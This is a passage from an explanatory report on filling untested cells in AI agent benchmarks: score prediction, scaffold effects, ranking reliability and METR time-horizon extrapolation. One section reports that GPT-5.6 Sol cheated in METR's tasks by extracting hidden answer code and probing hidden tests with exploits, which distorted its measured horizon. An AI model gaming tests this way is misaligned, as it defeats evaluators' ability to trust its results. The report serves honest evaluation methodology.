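Wang and colleagues reduced the error to between 13 and 22 points by adding written information. Their system searches for documents about the models and benchmarks, makes a statistical prediction, and then uses a language model to adjust it in light of related models. In one example, the statistical estimate for the model InternVL3-78B was 95.65. Because models of similar size had scored between 86.8 and 88.2, the language model lowered the estimate to 88.65, which was within 0.15 points of the real score.

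They also tested new models with only one or two known scores each. Ordinary matrix factorization had an error of 10.5 points, barely better than the 11.3 from averaging the model's mean and the benchmark's mean. Their own system had an error of 7.2.

### One ability score per model

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, summarises a model's results on an incomplete set of benchmarks as one ability score. The usual formula for such an index is

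s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where s is the expected score as a fraction, C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. An evaluator fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes to the known scores, and can then calculate an expected score for any empty cell.

On the logit scale this becomes a straight line, a(C − D). If every benchmark has the same slope, it reduces to the additive rule in logits, and A's estimated browsing score is 46%. If the browsing benchmark has twice the slope of the other two, A's lead in logits doubles and the estimate rises to 53%. Two agents aren't enough to tell which slope is right.

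The formula gives each model only one ability value, so it can't represent an agent that is good at coding and bad at browsing. Two models with the same ability get the same predicted score on every benchmark. In an analysis that Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite, Epoch's Greg Burnham found a pattern that general ability didn't capture and that depended on which company had made the model. An index is therefore better for tracking overall progress than for filling in a particular cell.

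### Correcting predictions with real runs

A different approach keeps the predictions but uses some real results to remove their bias. Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, apply it to the prompts within a benchmark. They run a new model on a random sample of prompts, then use matrix completion and older models' results to predict its score on every prompt. The final estimate is

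(average real score on the sample) − (average prediction on the sample − average prediction on all prompts).

In the earlier example, an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks drawn at random from a benchmark of 500. Suppose the predictions average 68% on those 100 tasks and 64% on all 500. This suggests that the sample was four points easier than the full benchmark, so the estimate drops from 70% to 66%.

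The correction works even if the predictions are poor. Because the sample is random, the mean prediction for the sampled prompts equals, on average, the mean prediction for all prompts, so the term in brackets averages zero. If every prediction is 20 points too high, both means rise by 20 and the error cancels out. To keep the comparison fair, Fisch and colleagues predict each sampled prompt's score with its real score hidden.

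Good predictions make the estimate more precise. On five text-generation benchmarks, the method narrowed confidence intervals by up to 30% compared with using the sampled scores alone. An evaluator would normally need about twice as many runs to get a 30% reduction. If the predictions are useless, one version of the method gives them little weight and does about as well as the ordinary average once the sample is large.

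The method can't fill in A's browsing score, because it needs some browsing results from A. It would help an evaluator who can run A on a small random sample of browsing tasks and has full results from other agents. The intervals would shrink much only if those agents resembled A, but the estimate would stay unbiased either way.

### Predicting a score from a description

When no model has attempted a new benchmark, the only evidence may be its description. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from research papers. For each one, they gave a language model a description of the task and how it was tested, without the benchmark's name or any scores, and asked it to predict the result.

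GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 14.7 points on results from 2023–2024 and 14.8 points on results from 2025. Guessing the overall average would have been off by 21.4 and 23.0 points. The 2025 results came after GPT-5's training data ended, so the similar error suggests that it wasn't just repeating published scores. In a small trial, seven PhD students made 140 predictions with an average error of 19.6 points, and GPT-5 did better on the same cases.

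Knowing other models' scores helps much more. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used GPT-5.5 to predict a missing score from the target model's known scores and the results of five similar models. Its median error was 4.70 points when the names of models and benchmarks were removed, almost the same as BenchPress's, and 3.50 when they were included. The names may have let GPT-5.5 use other information about the models from its training data, or reproduce the published score. A cell that nobody has tested has no published score, so 3.50 is probably too optimistic for such cells.

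Park and colleagues recommend using predictions from descriptions only to decide which benchmarks are worth building or running. About a third of the 100 largest errors on accuracy scores arose because the predictor underestimated how mistakes build up over several steps. Agent tasks often have dozens of steps, so a prediction of an agent's score from a description could easily be too high.

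## Carrying a result to an untested model or scaffold

BenchPress gives each model one row, whatever scaffold produced its scores. Suppose a company wants to run agent A's model in the company's own scaffold. Agent A scored 80% on coding using A's scaffold, but nobody has run the model in the company's. The company's configuration therefore has no scores, even though its model does.

### How much the scaffold moves a score

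*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the same model got very different scores in different scaffolds. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On HAL's short version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in SWE-agent, which is built for software repair, and 34% in HAL's general-purpose scaffold.

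*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined 134 submissions to the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 63.4% across nine scaffolds, while the top thirty submissions span only 8.8 points.

The names of the model and scaffold don't always identify a configuration. In five cases, the leaderboard has more than one submission with the same scaffold and model names, and the scores differ by 2.6 to 23.2 points. The developers probably changed the scaffold between submissions.

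These comparisons use whatever people chose to submit, so the scaffold may not be the only difference. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran a more controlled test. It changed only the scaffold setting on 15 TAU-bench retail tasks, and GPT-4o's score changed by four tasks. But chance alone could change a score by about two tasks, so the test is too small to prove much.

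Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice between leading models. One of their main comparisons is between Claude Opus 4.5's 9.5-point gap between scaffolds and the 4.9 points separating six leading models in SEAL. Leading models are close together by definition, so this comparison favours the scaffold. Liu and colleagues looked at a wider range of models and estimated that scaffold effects span about 38 points and model effects about 48.

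### Claims about a configuration and claims about a model

"Agent A solves 80% of these coding tasks" is a claim about a configuration, while "A's model is better at coding than B's model" is about the models and should hold in scaffolds other than the ones A and B use.

A customer who buys A as it stands needs only the claim about the configuration. The company with its own scaffold needs the claim about the model and also needs to know how well the model works with that scaffold. Like OpenAI, Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing models in one shared scaffold or a planned set of scaffolds. However, a ranking from a single scaffold may hold only in that scaffold.

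### Estimating a missing pairing

The simplest estimate for an untested pairing uses the additive rule again. Suppose two models have the following scores on one benchmark.

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 60 | 70 |
| Model Q | 50 | untested |

Scaffold 2 added ten points for P, so the rule estimates 60 for Q. This assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally.

Liu and colleagues fitted the additive rule to 20 scores from the SWE-bench leaderboard, covering ten scaffolds and seven models. It explained 98.9% of the variation. This is weak evidence for the rule, because it has 16 adjustable numbers (one overall level, nine scaffold differences and six model differences) and could hardly fail to fit 20 scores well. Stronger support would require accurate predictions of scores that weren't used in the fit.

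Another of their analyses gives a better idea of how accurate the additive rule would be. They found nine sets of two scaffolds and two models with all four scores available, and checked whether the gap between the scaffolds was the same for both models. Any difference between the two gaps is the error the rule would make when estimating one of the four scores from the other three. In six of the nine sets, the difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

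In one set of four scores, a scaffold from the company EPAM beat SWE-agent by 19 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 10 with Claude Sonnet 4. The additive rule assumes that the gap between scaffolds stays the same across models, so using it to estimate EPAM's score with Claude Sonnet 4 from the other three would have given a result about nine points too high. In another set, EPAM's scaffold and one called Agentless swapped ranks when the model changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o. An estimate from the additive rule would have been off by 15 points and ranked the wrong scaffold first.

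Changes in EPAM's scaffold over time may explain some of this. Its three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks, and Liu and colleagues averaged the three results. When they used the best submission instead, five of the nine differences were still significant.

### Ranking a new scaffold on some of the tasks

The company could avoid much of this guesswork by running its configuration on part of a benchmark. Ndzomga tested how well this works on eight benchmarks with 33 scaffolds. The proposed method has three steps:

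1. Use earlier agents' results to calculate the share of agents that solved each task.
2. Keep the tasks that between 30% and 70% of them solved.
3. Run the new agent on those tasks and rank it by its average.

The middle range suits ranking because, in a standard model of test questions, the information a task gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of solving it. The product is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and 0.09 at 10% or 90%.

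To simulate a new scaffold, Ndzomga held out all the agents that used one scaffold, chose tasks based on the other agents' results, and ranked the held-out agents on those tasks. Ndzomga also fitted a regression to the other agents' results to estimate each held-out agent's full score from its results on the chosen tasks.

Estimated rankings stayed much more accurate than estimated scores. Rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly, was 0.95 when Ndzomga left out one agent at a time and 0.92 for unseen scaffolds. It stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 across all five ways of splitting the data. R², which measures how well the estimated scores fit the actual ones, fell from 0.90 to 0.65 on unseen scaffolds. An R² of 1 means perfect estimates, and 0 means they are no better than giving every agent the average score. On Online Mind2Web, R² was negative, but the rank correlation was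 still above 0.90.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the task-selection method that worked best on each benchmark. Averaged over all the methods tried, rank correlation on unseen scaffolds was 0.87 and R² was 0.50. The 30–70% rule, applied without choosing the best method for each benchmark, had an average rank correlation of 0.93 on unseen scaffolds and removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. It didn't work on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, where only four of the 65 tasks fell in the range.

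Choosing tasks this way is also more reliable than drawing them at random for ranking agents. On Online Mind2Web, the 30–70% rule had an average rank correlation of 0.92. Random selections of the same size averaged 0.81, and the worst was 0.54.

### How ranks survive when scores don't

Suppose the regression predicts full scores of 50, 60 and 70 for three models in a new scaffold, and the real scores are 40, 50 and 60. Every prediction is ten points too high, but the order is perfect. R² compares the squared errors with the spread of the real scores around their average:

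R² = 1 − (10² + 10² + 10²) / (10² + 0² + 10²) = −0.5.

More generally, suppose an agent's full score y depends on its score x on the chosen tasks as

y = αx + β + ε,

where α and β are the same for every agent in that scaffold and ε is specific to the agent. The order is safe as long as α is positive and ε is too small to make two agents swap places. Accurate scores also require α and β to be the same in the new scaffold as in the old ones. A scaffold that handles hard tasks badly could change both without reordering the models.

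Ndzomga suggests that scaffolds rarely reorder models because it is hard to build one that lifts a weak model above a much stronger one. It may also be that few scaffolds are tuned to a particular model. The data can't show which explanation is right, and under either one, a scaffold could still reorder two nearly equal models.

As with BenchPress's rankings, high figures are also easier to get when the agents differ a lot. Liu and colleagues couldn't statistically separate any of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, even with all 500 tasks. A smaller set of tasks can therefore at best reproduce an uncertain order.

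Ndzomga advises evaluators to report ranks rather than scores from the reduced set of tasks, and not to use the method for claims about absolute capability. The method also can't estimate results for an agent with no runs, because the agent still has to attempt the chosen tasks.

### Separating the model from the scaffold

Ndzomga's results show that a configuration usually keeps its rank when it attempts fewer tasks, but not that a model keeps its rank when moved to another scaffold. Hardy and colleagues used generalizability theory to study whether it does. This method from psychology works out how much a test result depends on the test conditions.

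The method splits the variation in results into the components that Hardy and colleagues use for a single benchmark. The component sizes here are invented for a worked example.

| Component | What it measures | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Differences between models that persist across tasks and scaffolds | 1 |
| Model–task | Models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks | 1 |
| Model–scaffold | Models suiting some scaffolds better than others | 0.5 |
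| Scaffold | Differences between scaffolds that affect all models equally | 1 |
| Task–scaffold | Scaffolds doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks | 1 |
| Task | Differences in difficulty | 6 |
| Residual | Luck and anything else | 3.29 |

The variances are on the logit scale. The residual variance is always π²/3, or about 3.29, because logistic models fix the variance of the random part of a pass-or-fail result at that value.

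If every model attempts the same nₜ tasks in the same nₛ scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model–task)/nₜ + V(model–scaffold)/nₛ + V(residual)/(nₜnₛ)].

Only the model component counts as signal. The other terms in the denominator are noise that can change how the models rank, and each shrinks as the evaluator averages over more tasks or scaffolds. Task difficulty and general scaffold quality don't appear in the denominator because they raise or lower every model's score by the same amount.

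With two scaffolds and 50 tasks, the reliability is

1 / (1 + 1/50 + 0.5/2 + 3.29/100) = 1 / 1.303 = 0.77.

Most of the noise comes from the 0.25 variance for model–scaffold pairings, which adding tasks doesn't reduce. Even with unlimited tasks, reliability would be only 1/1.25 = 0.80. Using four scaffolds and 25 tasks gives higher reliability for the same number of runs.

| Scaffolds | Tasks | Runs per model | Reliability of the model ranking |
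|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.77 |
| 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.80 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.85 |

With these variances, the gains level off at about seven scaffolds. In practice, adding scaffolds would probably stop being worthwhile sooner, because getting each one to work takes engineering time that the formula doesn't include.

For a claim about configurations, the differences between scaffolds become part of the signal. The formula is then

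reliability = S / [S + (V(model–task) + V(task–scaffold) + V(residual))/nₜ],

where S is the sum of the model, scaffold and model–scaffold variances. In the example, S is 2.5 and the noise is 5.29/50, so the reliability is 0.96. The same 50 tasks thus rank configurations very reliably and models much less so.

### Results on nine agent benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues estimated these components from HAL's task-by-task results. The table gives the reliability of each kind of ranking.

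| Benchmark | Configurations | Models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
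| Online Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for configurations and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for models by less than 0.10 on every benchmark.

They also estimated how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks would agree between two scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers.

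Ndzomga's rank correlation of over 0.90 on unseen scaffolds came from comparing each agent's rank on some tasks with its rank on all of them, in the same scaffold, so it does not contradict the results for Online Mind2Web. Hardy and colleagues' comparable figure is the 0.974 for configurations. An evaluator can therefore rank configurations on Online Mind2Web from a third of its tasks and still know little about which model would do best in another scaffold.

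The low figures for models are uncertain, because HAL tried only two or three scaffolds per benchmark. The 95% interval for agreement between scaffolds runs from 0.004 to 0.577 on Online Mind2Web, and from 0.631 to 0.947 on CORE-Bench Hard. On USACO, only one of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds, so the benchmark's figure of 0.375 must depend heavily on the assumptions in the statistical model. Reliability also falls when the models are close in ability, so a low figure doesn't mean that the benchmark is bad.

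Combining benchmarks helps for ranking models generally. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. They checked their estimates of general model ability against results on four outside benchmarks. On average, the estimates ordered about 89% of model pairs correctly, compared with 73% for a plain average of HAL scores. This is encouraging because many of the outside results came from different scaffolds. But three of the four comparisons covered only six or seven models, and the improvement over the plain average was not statistically conclusive on any of the four.

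### Reliable ranks with unreliable scores

If the company needs to know whether a model will solve at least 60% of its tasks, the models' ranking isn't enough. A poor scaffold that lowers every model's score by 15 points leaves the ranking unchanged but could put all of them below 60%.

For a claim about a model's score, the noise therefore includes task difficulty, scaffold quality and the task–scaffold component. In the worked example with two scaffolds and 50 tasks, the reliability becomes

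1 / (1 + 7/50 + 1.5/2 + 4.29/100) = 0.52,

compared with 0.77 for the ranking. The largest term, 1.5/2, comes from having tried only two scaffolds.

Hardy and colleagues found the same pattern in HAL's data. Reliability was lower for scores than for ranks on all nine benchmarks, and on several it stayed near zero no matter how many tasks they assumed. They conclude that the data can't support reliable absolute scores for models.

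### Which untested configurations the data can reach

| Untested case | What existing results support |
|---|---|
| A tested configuration on more tasks of the same kind | A reliable rank, and a score with a margin of error |
| A new scaffold that has attempted some of the tasks | A fairly reliable rank, and a rough score |
| A tested model in a scaffold tested only with other models | A rough estimate that can be 15 points off |
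| A tested model in a scaffold nobody has tested | The model's average in similar scaffolds, but no useful score for this one |
| An untested model in a tested scaffold | The average of earlier models in that scaffold |
| A model and scaffold with no link to any tested configuration | Nothing, so the cell stays unproven |

The fourth case is the company's plan to put A's model in its own scaffold. Hardy and colleagues estimated variances for all nine benchmarks together, and adding up those that involve the scaffold, apart from the task–scaffold one, gives a standard deviation of about 1.24 logits. The company's scaffold could easily be one standard deviation worse or better than average. If a model solves a task half the time in an average scaffold, it would solve it about 22% of the time in the worse scaffold and about 78% of the time in the better one.

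Even the average is a fair guide only if the company's scaffold resembles the tested ones. Hardy and colleagues say their data don't support claims about unrelated scaffolds or causal claims about replacing one scaffold with another. HAL used most scaffolds on only one benchmark, and the data don't support precise estimates for those either.

Results can be compared only if a chain of shared models or scaffolds connects them. Suppose model R has run only in scaffold 3, where it scored 60, and model S only in scaffold 4, where it scored 70. These scores are equally consistent with S being ten points better than R and with scaffold 4 being ten points better than scaffold 3.

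A third model that has run in both scaffolds would let us estimate the difference between them. If it scored 50 in scaffold 3 and 65 in scaffold 4, scaffold 4 seems to add 15 points. Under the additive rule, R would score about 75 in scaffold 4, five points more than S.

Even when there is no link, a statistical program may print an estimate, because it assumes that unknown effects are close to average. Hardy and colleagues warn that this doesn't make up for the missing evidence. HAL's grid is connected, but Online Mind2Web is linked to the rest only by the Browser-Use scaffold, which it shares with AssistantBench. A developer that tests its own model only in its own scaffold, on tasks nobody else has run, has no link to HAL.

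### If only the best scaffold matters

Many users would say that averaging over scaffolds is pointless, because they will use each model in the scaffold that suits it best. A ranking that penalises a model for doing badly in an unsuitable scaffold misleads them.

For someone choosing between finished products, this is right. Their claim is about configurations, and existing benchmarks rank those reliably.

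Nobody knows which scaffold is best for a model until they have tried several, and some models are tried in many more scaffolds than others. In HAL's data, 12 of the 54 models have run in only one scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores span 30 points across nine scaffolds, about what one would expect if scaffold effects were normally distributed with a standard deviation of ten points. In that case, a model's best score from nine scaffolds would be about 15 points higher, on average, than an equally good model's score from one randomly chosen scaffold. A model's best published score therefore depends partly on how many scaffolds people have tried it in.

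The highest of several scores is also likely to be too high, as with the private model versions tested on Chatbot Arena. The evaluator should therefore rerun the winning configuration on new tasks before reporting its score.

Some users can't switch to the best scaffold. If a company has to use its own for security reasons, a few runs in that scaffold are the most useful evidence. On HAL's version of SWE-bench Verified, Ndzomga's rule keeps 21 of the 50 tasks. Running these would cost about $70 at the median cost of a run, and the company could compare its results with those of every configuration that has attempted the same tasks.

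## Extrapolating to tasks longer than any tested

The company can test its own configuration because suitable tasks already exist, but there may be none for very long jobs. If the longest task in a suite takes a skilled person 30 hours, any success rate for a 40-hour task has to be an estimate based on results from shorter tasks.

Estimating within the tested range is much safer than extrapolating beyond it. Suppose an agent solves 80% of two-hour tasks and 60% of eight-hour tasks. A straight line and an S-shaped logistic curve fit these two results equally well. For four-hour tasks, the line gives 73% and the logistic curve gives 71%. For 40-hour tasks, the logistic curve gives 32%, but the line has already reached zero at 26 hours.

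### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an agent has an estimated 50% chance of completing. It isn't how long the agent can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

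Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method:

1. METR pays people with relevant expertise to do the tasks and averages their successful times (using the geometric mean). If it has no usable human time for a task, it estimates one.
2. It runs each agent on each task several times, usually six to eight, and marks each run as a pass or a fail.
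3. It fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
4. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t the task's length, h the 50% horizon and β the steepness. The logarithm means that only ratios of lengths matter. Doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 2^β, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty.

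That assumption doesn't hold everywhere. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Elsewhere the relationship was close to a straight line, but this is known only for the task lengths METR tested.

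A success rate at a given length also averages over large differences between tasks. When GPT-5 attempted tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third of them, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Tasks and models without results

The curve is fitted only to the tasks for which a model has results, and it in effect supplies the missing result for any task without a valid run.

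METR usually leaves out models it hasn't run. When it expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others had been withdrawn, some needed major changes to the scaffold, and some had been too weak at release to affect the trend. In August 2026, METR's tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon.

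To extend its trend back to 2019, METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because it never ran those models on the new task suite. The old and new estimates aren't fully comparable, since changing the tasks can change a model's time horizon substantially. With the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

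### Why Claude Mythos Preview got a bound

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to the tracker in May. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the result as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR described this as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks".

Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long. To find the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, an evaluator needs many tasks shorter than that and many longer ones that the agent usually fails. With so few long tasks, the estimate depends largely on a handful of results and the slope from shorter tasks. On the day METR added Mythos Preview, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

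The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In a March 2026 post on its modelling choices, METR calculates that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too long than too short, which inflates the highest horizons. Correcting for this might lower Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by 25–40%, though METR is very unsure how large the effect is.

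METR says "at least 16 hours" because it doesn't trust its measurements beyond that length. The figure is easy to misread as a statistical guarantee. The lower limit with statistical support is 8.5 hours, where the interval starts, so the data don't rule out a horizon well below 16.

### What the curve gives for a 40-hour task

Suppose Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours and its 80% horizon is 3.1 hours. The two horizons fix the slope:

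β = log 4 / log(16/3.1) = 0.845.

The estimated success rate on a 40-hour task is 32%, because (40/16)^0.845 is 2.17 and 1/(1 + 2.17) is 0.32. With the slope held fixed, the two ends of the horizon's interval give estimates of 21% and 57%.

No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so there is no result to check the 32% against. The range of 21% to 57% is also too narrow, because it doesn't account for error in the slope or for the possibility that the logistic curve stops holding on tasks longer than those tested.

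Other curves fit the same horizons but predict different success rates on long tasks. METR tried several on its data, including the Weibull curve, which engineers use to model how long parts last before they fail. The Weibull curve predicted results on held-out groups of tasks about as well as the logistic curve did. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggests a simpler pattern, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each further hour of a task. Its success rate would then halve with every additional 16 hours of task length.

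| Curve | 3.1 hours | 16 hours | 40 hours | 167 hours (a working month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 80% | 50% | 32% | 12% |
| Weibull | 80% | 50% | 27% | 3% |
| Half-life | 87% | 50% | 18% | under 0.1% |

The half-life curve has no separate slope, so it can't match the 80% horizon. The other two curves agree exactly at both horizons, but their estimates for a month-long task differ by a factor of four.

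Better results on very short tasks can also lower the estimate for very long ones. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails easy tasks, which makes the fitted logistic curve shallower. METR refitted the curve as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to just over two hours. Calculated from those horizons, its estimated success rate on a 40-hour task falls from about 33% to about 20%.

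Checking the estimate directly by timing one successful person on each of twenty 40-hour tasks would take 800 hours of human work, about a third of all the human testing time in Kwa and colleagues' study. If the agent then attempted each task once, its success rate would have a standard error of about ten percentage points. We might detect a serious error in the estimate this way, but we couldn't reliably distinguish between the curves in the table at 40 hours.

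### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. The estimated horizon depends heavily on how METR counts these runs.

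| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The gap arises because the success rate depends on how the evaluator treats cheating runs. Suppose an agent makes six attempts at a task, of which two are honest successes, one is an honest failure and three are cheating runs. Its success rate is 33% if the cheating runs count as failures, 67% if they are discarded and 83% if they count as successes. If all six attempts are cheating runs, discarding them leaves no result for the task. This happened with several of the long tasks that would have been most useful to METR for estimating Sol's horizon, which helps explain why the estimate's upper limit was more than five working years.

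Discarding the runs in which Sol cheated may leave a biased sample, though it seems the natural choice because a task with only invalid runs is untested. If Sol cheated mostly on tasks it couldn't solve honestly, discarding those runs removes hidden failures and makes the estimated horizon too long. Counting them as failures may make it too short, as with GPT-5.4. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

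METR still had to judge whether Sol was dangerous. From other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR's conclusion is an estimate from other cells, and a reasonable one given the evidence it had, but like a BenchPress prediction, it could miss a model that had jumped well ahead of the rest.

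### METR's longer tasks

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues present evidence from tests of public models on work relevant to AI research. They also find that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", as the paper's full title says.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The 16-hour limit therefore applies to the earlier suite. Some of the new task lengths are estimates of how long people would take, so they may have errors like those in METR's older estimates.

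The open-ended tasks also show why length alone may not predict success. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. They could score the designs by hand, whereas the earlier suite used only tasks that software could score. If a typical week-long project needs more judgement than a typical one-hour task, a curve fitted to the earlier suite will overestimate success on week-long projects.

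### Whether to publish extrapolated horizons

People extrapolate time horizons either to estimate how an existing model would do on longer tasks, as with the 40-hour task, or to predict what later models will do by extending the trend in horizons. The evidence for the second use is better.

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon, because a suite that is too easy or too hard shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. In 2025 they found that horizons doubled about every seven months and projected that they would reach one month around mid-2029. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the true trend would reach any given length about 23 months (3.3 doublings) later. Growth has since been faster than they projected. Starting from o3's two hours in April 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives a little over five hours by February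 2026, when METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of four months, an error of that size would shift a forecast date by about five months. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, it could put the estimated success rate on a 40-hour task anywhere from 19% to 48%.

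The best argument for publishing extrapolated horizons is that people have to prepare for capable models before anyone can test them. A developer that waits for a reliable suite of month-long tasks may have a model that can do them before the suite is ready. A rough forecast with stated assumptions is more useful for planning than no forecast. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, calling METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

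*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends METR's trend to horizons of 40, 167 and 2,000 hours. Following METR's rule, it leaves out models with measured horizons above 16 hours. This avoids unreliable numbers, but excluding models because they scored highly can make growth look slower than it is. A statistical method for censored data could instead include these models using only the fact that their horizons are above some limit.

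A more basic criticism is that the trend may not describe ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the extrapolations greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Staff choose which tasks to hand over and how to judge the results, so the comparison with METR's fixed suite isn't exact. It is still evidence against using a horizon measured on automatically scored tasks to forecast performance in a research job.

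Kwa and colleagues' results are less discouraging. Models did worse on their "messier" tasks, which were more like real work, but improved at a similar rate on them. That supports using the trend to estimate how fast AI is improving more than it supports any particular success rate. An evaluator could reasonably forecast when models will reach a 40-hour horizon, provided they state the doubling time and the task suite. The 32% for Mythos Preview is much harder to defend as a result about that model. If evaluators print it at all, they should put the 27% and 18% from the other curves beside it and state that the model has attempted no 40-hour tasks.

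## Choosing between a blank and an estimate

Whether an untested cell covers a 40-hour task or a whole benchmark, an evaluator can leave it blank, fill it with an estimate as if it were a score, or mark it untested and put a labelled estimate with an interval beside the measured scores.

For agent A in the invented grid, the additive rule gives a browsing score of 45. The interval around that score has to be based on the errors of such estimates elsewhere. BenchPress had a median error of 9.2 points for new models with one known score. If such errors follow a bell curve, 90% of them fall within about 22 points, so A's interval runs from 23 to 67. It may still be too narrow, because the estimate for A relies on scores from only one other agent.

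| Rule | Coding | Data work | Browsing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it blank | 80 | 70 | untested | not given |
| Fill it | 80 | 70 | 45 | 65 |
| Show a labelled estimate | 80 | 70 | untested (estimate 45, interval 23 to 67) | estimate 65, interval 58 to 72 |

Agent B's measured scores of 75, 65 and 40 average 60.

### Which rule suits which use

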